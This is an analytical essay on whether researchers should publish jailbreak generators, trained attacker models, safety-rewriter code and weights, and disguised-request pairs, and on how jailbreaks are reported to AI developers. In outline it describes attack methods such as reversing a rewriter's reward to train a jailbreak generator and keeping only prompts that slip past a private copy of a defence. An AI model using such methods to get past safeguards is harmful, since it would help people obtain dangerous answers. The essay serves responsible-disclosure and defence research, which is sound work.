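An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would recruit teams of attackers, some experienced and some not, and give them all everything that is already public. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would also get an artifact such as a judge, a trained attacker model or a set of pairs. The saving would be the difference in the money, time and queries the two groups use before they find a jailbreak that works. Testing one artifact at a time would show which ones matter. People would need to check whether the jailbreaks worked, because automated judges count some failures as successes.

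Each search would end when it found a universal jailbreak, as Timm and colleagues define it. Their results also give an idea of how large the experiment would need to be. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, about one random combination in 56 was universal. If each try is independent, the standard deviation of the number of tries per search is about equal to the mean, so a single search gives almost no information about the average. The average of 100 searches would have a standard error of about 10 percent. At $278 a search, 100 searches with the artifact and 100 without would cost at most about $56,000 plus staff costs, provided the artifact did not make searches more expensive.

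That would be enough to detect a saving of a third or more on a weakly protected model. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so there is no baseline for measuring a saving. For models like these, the experiment would have to fix a budget and compare how many teams succeed with and without the artifact.

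## What should researchers publish, and what do they withhold?

Researchers who train attackers and defenders have no common rule about what to release. In the five examples below, every group publishes at least a description of its method. The groups differ mainly in whether they release trained attackers and working attack prompts.

### What five groups decided

| Work | Made public | Withheld or restricted | Main reason given |
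|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Defender's weights, training code, tests, an edited archive of attacks | Attacker's weights; the full archive requires a promise not to misuse it | Others could misuse the attacks |
| Paulus and colleagues | Code | They advise keeping attack prompts, training records and attacker weights in controlled settings | The attacker should serve authorised testing only |
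| Shah and colleagues | Defences and attackers | Nothing named | Stronger attacks are already public |
| Nasr and colleagues | Findings, attack methods, sample attacks | Nothing named | Secrecy would leave people trusting weak defences |
| OpenAI | A description and one demonstration | Apparently the attacker itself | None stated |

Yu and colleagues withhold their trained attacker, which works on a commercial model it never trained against. It obtained unsafe answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 65 percent of harmful requests, compared with 25 percent for an untrained attacker. Their public archive keeps the structure of each attack but removes the operational details. This stops people from copying the attacks directly, but the structure will probably stay useful longer than the details would.

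The paper is unclear about whether the attacker's training code was released. One passage lists "training code" among the released items, and another lists only "defender training code". A skilled group with the attacker's code could rebuild the withheld weights on a single server with eight processors, which is all the researchers needed. Withholding the weights therefore mainly stops people who lack the skill or the hardware to train their own.

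The same is true of AdvGame, the system built by Paulus and colleagues. They describe its attacker as a general-purpose tool for testing any model, which is a good reason to control who has it. But they also link to public code for training the attacker and defender together. Each of their training runs took at most 48 hours on 16 processors, or 768 processor-hours. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, replacing a withheld attacker would cost about $2,300, plus the work of getting the code to run.

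Shah and colleagues admit that their attackers could be a starting point for attacks on other systems. They judge the release worthwhile because it lets others check how well the defences work, and they think it gives attackers no meaningful help beyond what is already public. Nasr and colleagues go further, writing that "not publishing these results would be more dangerous". They worry that companies would otherwise deploy defences that only appear to work.

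OpenAI promises to "share what we can" and announces no release of its attacker, so it has presumably kept the attacker inside the company. That makes sense because the attacker learned partly from the browser agent's private reasoning, and a released copy would give outsiders some of what it learned.

Decisions to publish or withhold roughly match how many people each attacker could harm. Shah and colleagues trained their attacker against particular versions of fairly small open models, while OpenAI trained its attacker against a product in daily use. Nasr and colleagues mostly attacked research prototypes, which few people rely on, although one of the twelve defences, Model Armor, is a Google product.

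### The NeurIPS question on safeguards

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist about their paper. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing "data or models that have a high risk for misuse". Under its guidelines, authors should answer "not applicable" if the paper poses no such risks. Otherwise they should control how people use what they release, for example by making users accept restrictions or by adding safety filters. NeurIPS acknowledges that providing effective safeguards is difficult and asks authors to make a good-faith effort.

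Yu and colleagues answer yes and list their restrictions. In *Robust Critics*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) answer that the question does not apply because they release no attacker models and propose no attack methods. These reasons do not fully support their answer, since a paper can pose a risk of misuse without containing an attacker. A defence that someone can reverse might be an example.

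Their own defence can be reversed, at least on paper. At each turn of a conversation, the target model writes several guesses about what the user wants. A small trained model, the critic, gives each guess a score Q that estimates how well the conversation will go if the target acts on it. The system then picks one guess at random, with probabilities

P(guess) = e^Q / (sum of e^Q over all guesses)

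and the target answers accordingly. Suppose a user is hostile, and the critic gives a score of 2 to the guess "hostile" and 0 to the guess "well-meaning". The system picks "hostile" with a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or 88 percent. If someone reversed the sign of every score, the probability would fall to 12 percent, and the target would usually treat the attacker as a friend.

Reversing the critic is harmless in practice, because only someone who runs the system could change the scores, and that person could already turn the critic off. "Not applicable" is therefore a reasonable answer for this paper, though the better reason for it is that the reversal gives an attacker nothing new.

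The answer would be harder to defend for some safety rewriters. Training pairs like those of Kaneko and colleagues, which include attacks optimised against real models, carry a risk of misuse if released, even if the paper is entirely about defence. The pairs of ordinary and improved prompts that Wang and colleagues used would be almost useless to an attacker. Authors should base their answer on what they release, whatever the paper's purpose.

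The question also leaves out code, covering only data and models. In a separate question, the organisers encourage authors to release code but say that they cannot reject a paper simply for not including it. In another, on broader impacts, they ask authors to point out any direct path from their work to harm. For example, authors should mention that a better image generator could produce deepfakes, but they needn't mention that a generic training algorithm could help people produce them faster.

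A safety rewriter's training code falls between those two examples. The policy gradient is generic, but the code also connects a rewording model to a target and a judge, which is most of what a jailbreak generator needs. It would be reasonable to expect authors to mention this overlap in a sentence or two. Doing so would tell attackers very little and would prompt authors to check their data before release.

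A group can restrict access to its attacker and still meet the conference's expectations for reproducibility. The organisers want other researchers to have some way of checking a paper's main results, which for a new model can mean access to the model, but they accept access limited to registered users.

### Whom publication helps

The most developed framework for these decisions is older than learned jailbreak generators. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), after a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the weights of the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that withholding the weights was futile. A team at the University of Washington published Grover,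 a model designed to write fake news, arguing that defenders needed to study the threat.

Both sides of the debate over publication borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the analogy holds. They compared how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, leaving aside other benefits such as scientific progress.

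How much publishing helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and how easily defensive knowledge converts into an attack. For example, someone can use a published detector to learn how to avoid detection. Defenders, too, gain little from what they already know or can't use. Their gain also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

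Publication helps people of middling ability most, because the least capable cannot apply the knowledge and the most capable could have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls in it depends on what researchers publish. A new insight mostly helps experts who nearly had it already. Code helps less skilled people, who can't rebuild it from the paper as experts can. Model weights help people who can't afford the training. A finished tool that needs no skill extends the zone to almost everyone.

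For ordinary software, the framework tends to favour publication. Programmers can often fix a flaw completely within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix to users. Attackers would also find many flaws without help. AI misuse is often harder to fix because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

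A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond to a jailbreak as it would to a software flaw, by updating the model for every user at once. But the repair is rarely complete, as AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 suggest. Nobody can force an update on people who have downloaded a model's weights, so even a complete repair would reach only some copies of an open model.

### If everyone reasons the same way

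Researchers often defend a release by pointing out that others have published something similar or soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set this argument aside and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Suppose ten groups each have a jailbreak generator of about the same strength, and access to any one of them reduces the effort an attack takes from 100 units to 60. If nine groups publish theirs, the tenth doesn't make attacks any easier by publishing too. Each group can make this argument if it expects the others to publish. But if all ten act on it, an attack takes 40 units less effort than if all ten had withheld their generators.

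The example shows why a prediction about what other groups will do is a weak excuse. The example is less convincing when an equivalent attacker is already public, because no agreement among researchers can withdraw a model that people have downloaded, such as Jailbreak-R1. Shah and colleagues rely on attacks that others had already published, so their argument is stronger than a prediction. Shevlane and Dafoe's proposed rule still matters for the next, more capable attacker, which has no public equivalent yet.

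### The parts of a safety rewriter

Under the framework, the answer differs among the four things that a group with a safety rewriter could publish. The table's entries are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, not measurements.

| Part | Could attackers get it anyway? | Skill needed to misuse it | How easily it becomes an attack | Gain to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Yes | High | Easily, but it still needs everything else | Large |
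| Code | Mostly | Medium to high | With a changed reward | Medium |
| Rewriter's weights | Sometimes | Medium | Mainly as a target to practise on | Large for small companies |
| Pairs of plain and disguised requests | Only if they are old | Low | Immediately | Large |

The idea of reversing a safety rewriter's reward to train a jailbreak generator is safe to publish, because the attack version of this training loop has been public since 2022. Withholding it would mostly leave defenders uninformed.

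Code for training only a rewriter is nearly as safe to release, because a person able to run it could probably assemble the same loop from public software. Code that trains an attacker and a defender together is riskier, because it contains a working reward for the attacker and solutions to problems such as repetitive attacks. Groups that release such systems could leave out the attacker's side, so that others could train a defender against stored attacks but could not reproduce the full method. One of the two descriptions by Yu and colleagues implies that they did this.

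The main risk of publishing a rewriter's weights is that an attacker can test prompts against a private copy for as long as they like. Reversing the finished weights is a smaller risk, since the sign of the reward matters only during training. Shevlane and Dafoe describe the same problem of private testing with Grover, whose developers also built a detector for its articles. When the developers discarded every article that the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many of those articles. An attacker with a copy of a rewriter can likewise keep only the prompts that get through. A company could publish a research version of its rewriter and deploy a separately trained one, although some attacks would probably work on both.

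The pairs need the most care. Someone with no technical skill can paste a disguised request into a chatbot, so the pairs are the closest thing to a finished tool. Defenders also want them, because good ones are hard to collect. A sensible compromise is to publish pairs that no longer work on models in wide use and give only vetted researchers access to the rest. The group would have to test the pairs on current models before release, but that takes far less work than collecting them.

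### The case for publishing

Developers are poor judges of how well their own defences work. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked nearly perfect in their developers' tests. Without outside testing, companies might have relied on these defences while giving their models access to private email or payment systems.

Nasr and colleagues ask researchers to spend time trying to break their own defence before publishing it, and then to make it as easy as possible for others to try. They suggest publishing the code and offering a simple way to interact with the defence. Easy access matters because human attackers still succeeded where automated ones failed, and most of those people would not set up a research system just to test it.

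Secrecy also protects less than it seems to. Security researchers traditionally assume that an attacker knows how a system works, a principle that Nasr and colleagues trace to 1883. Their results for MELON, a defence that relies on a hidden check, suggest that keeping the design secret stopped only roughly a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which is useful but not enough to rely on.

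Openness also affects who can defend themselves. OpenAI can train its own attacker and fix the weaknesses it finds. A small company that builds an application on someone else's model probably can't, so it depends on published defences and honest figures on how well they work. Its strongest reason for wanting researchers to publish is that it would otherwise have to trust sellers' claims.

These arguments support publishing defences, attack results and attack methods more strongly than publishing the weights of a trained attacker, because a proper test needs an attacker trained on the particular defence. An existing attacker can still save a tester time as a starting point, but it saves everyone else the same time. Testers also don't always need to download the defence. Nasr and colleagues broke Model Armor, which is proprietary, using only its verdicts and confidence scores.

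### The case for holding back

A trained attacker model or a set of working prompts gives people abilities they could not have acquired themselves. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. People who learn jailbreaking this way are unlikely to train a model with reinforcement learning, but they could use prompts written by somebody else's model, and perhaps run the model too.

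Publication is also hard to justify if repairing a weakness takes longer than attacking it. Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak privately and publishes it 90 days later. If the developer repairs the weakness within 14 days, the jailbreak no longer works on that model when it is published. If the repair takes a year, attackers can use the published jailbreak for about nine months.

People disagree about how quickly developers can repair a model. Google says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and gives this as a reason for not running a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. Both could be right, since blocking one class quickly doesn't remove the general weakness. The difference matters for jailbreak generators, because a generator can switch to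 another class when one is blocked.

Unclear evidence also favours withholding an attacker, because a group can release it later but cannot take it back once it is out. People may deploy weak defences in the meantime, but publishing the attacker's results without its weights avoids much of that risk.

There is therefore a strong case for restricting new attackers that work on widely used models and prompts that still succeed, but a weak one for restricting ideas, attackers tied to a research model, and prompts that developers have already blocked. Separating these cases resolves much of the disagreement between Nasr and colleagues and the more cautious groups, since neither Yu and colleagues nor Paulus and colleagues object to publishing methods or results.

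### Reporting a jailbreak

A researcher who decides not to publish a jailbreak may have nowhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both faced this problem. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had produced instructions for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

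By their account, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks that concern biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, but researchers must first be admitted to the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. It is unclear whether a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may tell other companies whose models it also works on.

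The company that receives a report also decides how serious it is, often by criteria it doesn't publish. It has a reason to rate the report low, because a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. Legal scholars have also warned that a written record of a risk could later help someone sue the company for negligence, which gives it a reason not to acknowledge the report at all. Researchers face legal risks too, because testing for harmful answers usually breaks the company's terms of use.

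Anthropic has a more open programme for jailbreaks that enable cyber attacks with its model Claude Fable 5. Anyone can report one without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it set up the programme after the US government suspended access to the model within days of its launch. They are tentative about the cause, attributing the suspension in one place to "an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak" and in another to the model's reported cyber capabilities.

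They conclude that a programme's openness depends more on outside pressure than on the severity of the risk. That is plausible, but two programmes at one company are weak evidence for it. There is also a safety reason to treat cyber and biological risks differently, because software makers can repair the flaws that a cyber attack exploits, but nobody can withdraw instructions for a biological weapon once people have them.

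### Proposals for a common system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now. Confidentiality agreements should still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers should be free to describe their work in general terms after the flaw is repaired or a fixed waiting period ends. They should also be free to inform governments and other affected developers. Developers should publish their criteria for rating severity in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. Reporting programmes should run all year and cover many kinds of harm. Developers should also regularly share data about jailbreaks and ways to stop them.

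The main longer-term proposal is an independent clearing house. It would receive jailbreak reports, rate them by a common standard and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The details would stay secret for a limited period while developers fixed the problem. Afterwards the researcher could publish and receive a payment funded by the developers. The clearing house would also publish figures on how common jailbreaks are and how long fixes take. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws in a similar way since 1988.

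Parts of such a system already exist, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave:

- Anthropic published a Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, after the government's intervention over Fable 5. It could become a common standard for rating cyber jailbreaks.
- FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released in July 2026, sends reports of AI flaws directly to CERT/CC. It is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.
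- The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has arranged an agreement under which members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can share information about jailbreaks and defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to disclose how much they use it.

The proposals would make severity ratings more credible and end most of the indefinite secrecy. Their success depends on cooperation from companies that now exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes, including Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both find and report jailbreaks, so they have an interest in the outcome, but this doesn't weaken their account of how the programmes work.

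### Single jailbreaks and trained generators

Most of these arrangements deal with one jailbreak at a time. The table compares how they would apply to a single jailbreak and to a trained generator, based on the NeurIPS guidelines and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's descriptions of the other schemes.

| Arrangement | Single jailbreak | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS safeguards question | Covered if it is in a released dataset | Covered if authors release the model |
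| OpenAI's and Anthropic's confidentiality agreements | Covered | Covers findings submitted, but not clearly the generator |
| Anthropic's open cyber programme | Covered for Fable 5 | Only the jailbreaks it finds |
| Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework | Covered for cyber attacks | Only the jailbreaks it finds |
| FLARE-AI and the proposed clearing house | Covered | Only the weaknesses it reveals |
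| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Covered | Perhaps the data it produces |

Only the NeurIPS question clearly covers a trained generator, and it applies only to papers submitted to that conference. It does not apply to a company that keeps its generator private or a group that posts one online without submitting a paper.

Rules for single jailbreaks do not transfer easily to generators. Once a developer repairs a reported jailbreak, the waiting period before publication can end, but there is no comparable repair for a generator. Suppose a developer blocks 95 of 100 jailbreaks from a generator. If the generator's owner then trains it against the repaired model and 60 of its next 100 attempts succeed, the first 100 jailbreaks were a poor measure of the danger. A useful rating would have to include which models the generator works on, how many attempts it needs, and how much of its success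 rate retraining restores after a repair.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the proposed clearing house could securely store shared datasets so that developers can train classifiers on them. It could also store trained generators and run them against a model or a new defence on request, so that testers get the results without the weights. Small companies and university researchers could then use strong attackers that only the largest developers can build today. But a collection of the best attackers would be worth stealing, so the clearing house would need much better security than a research group usually has.
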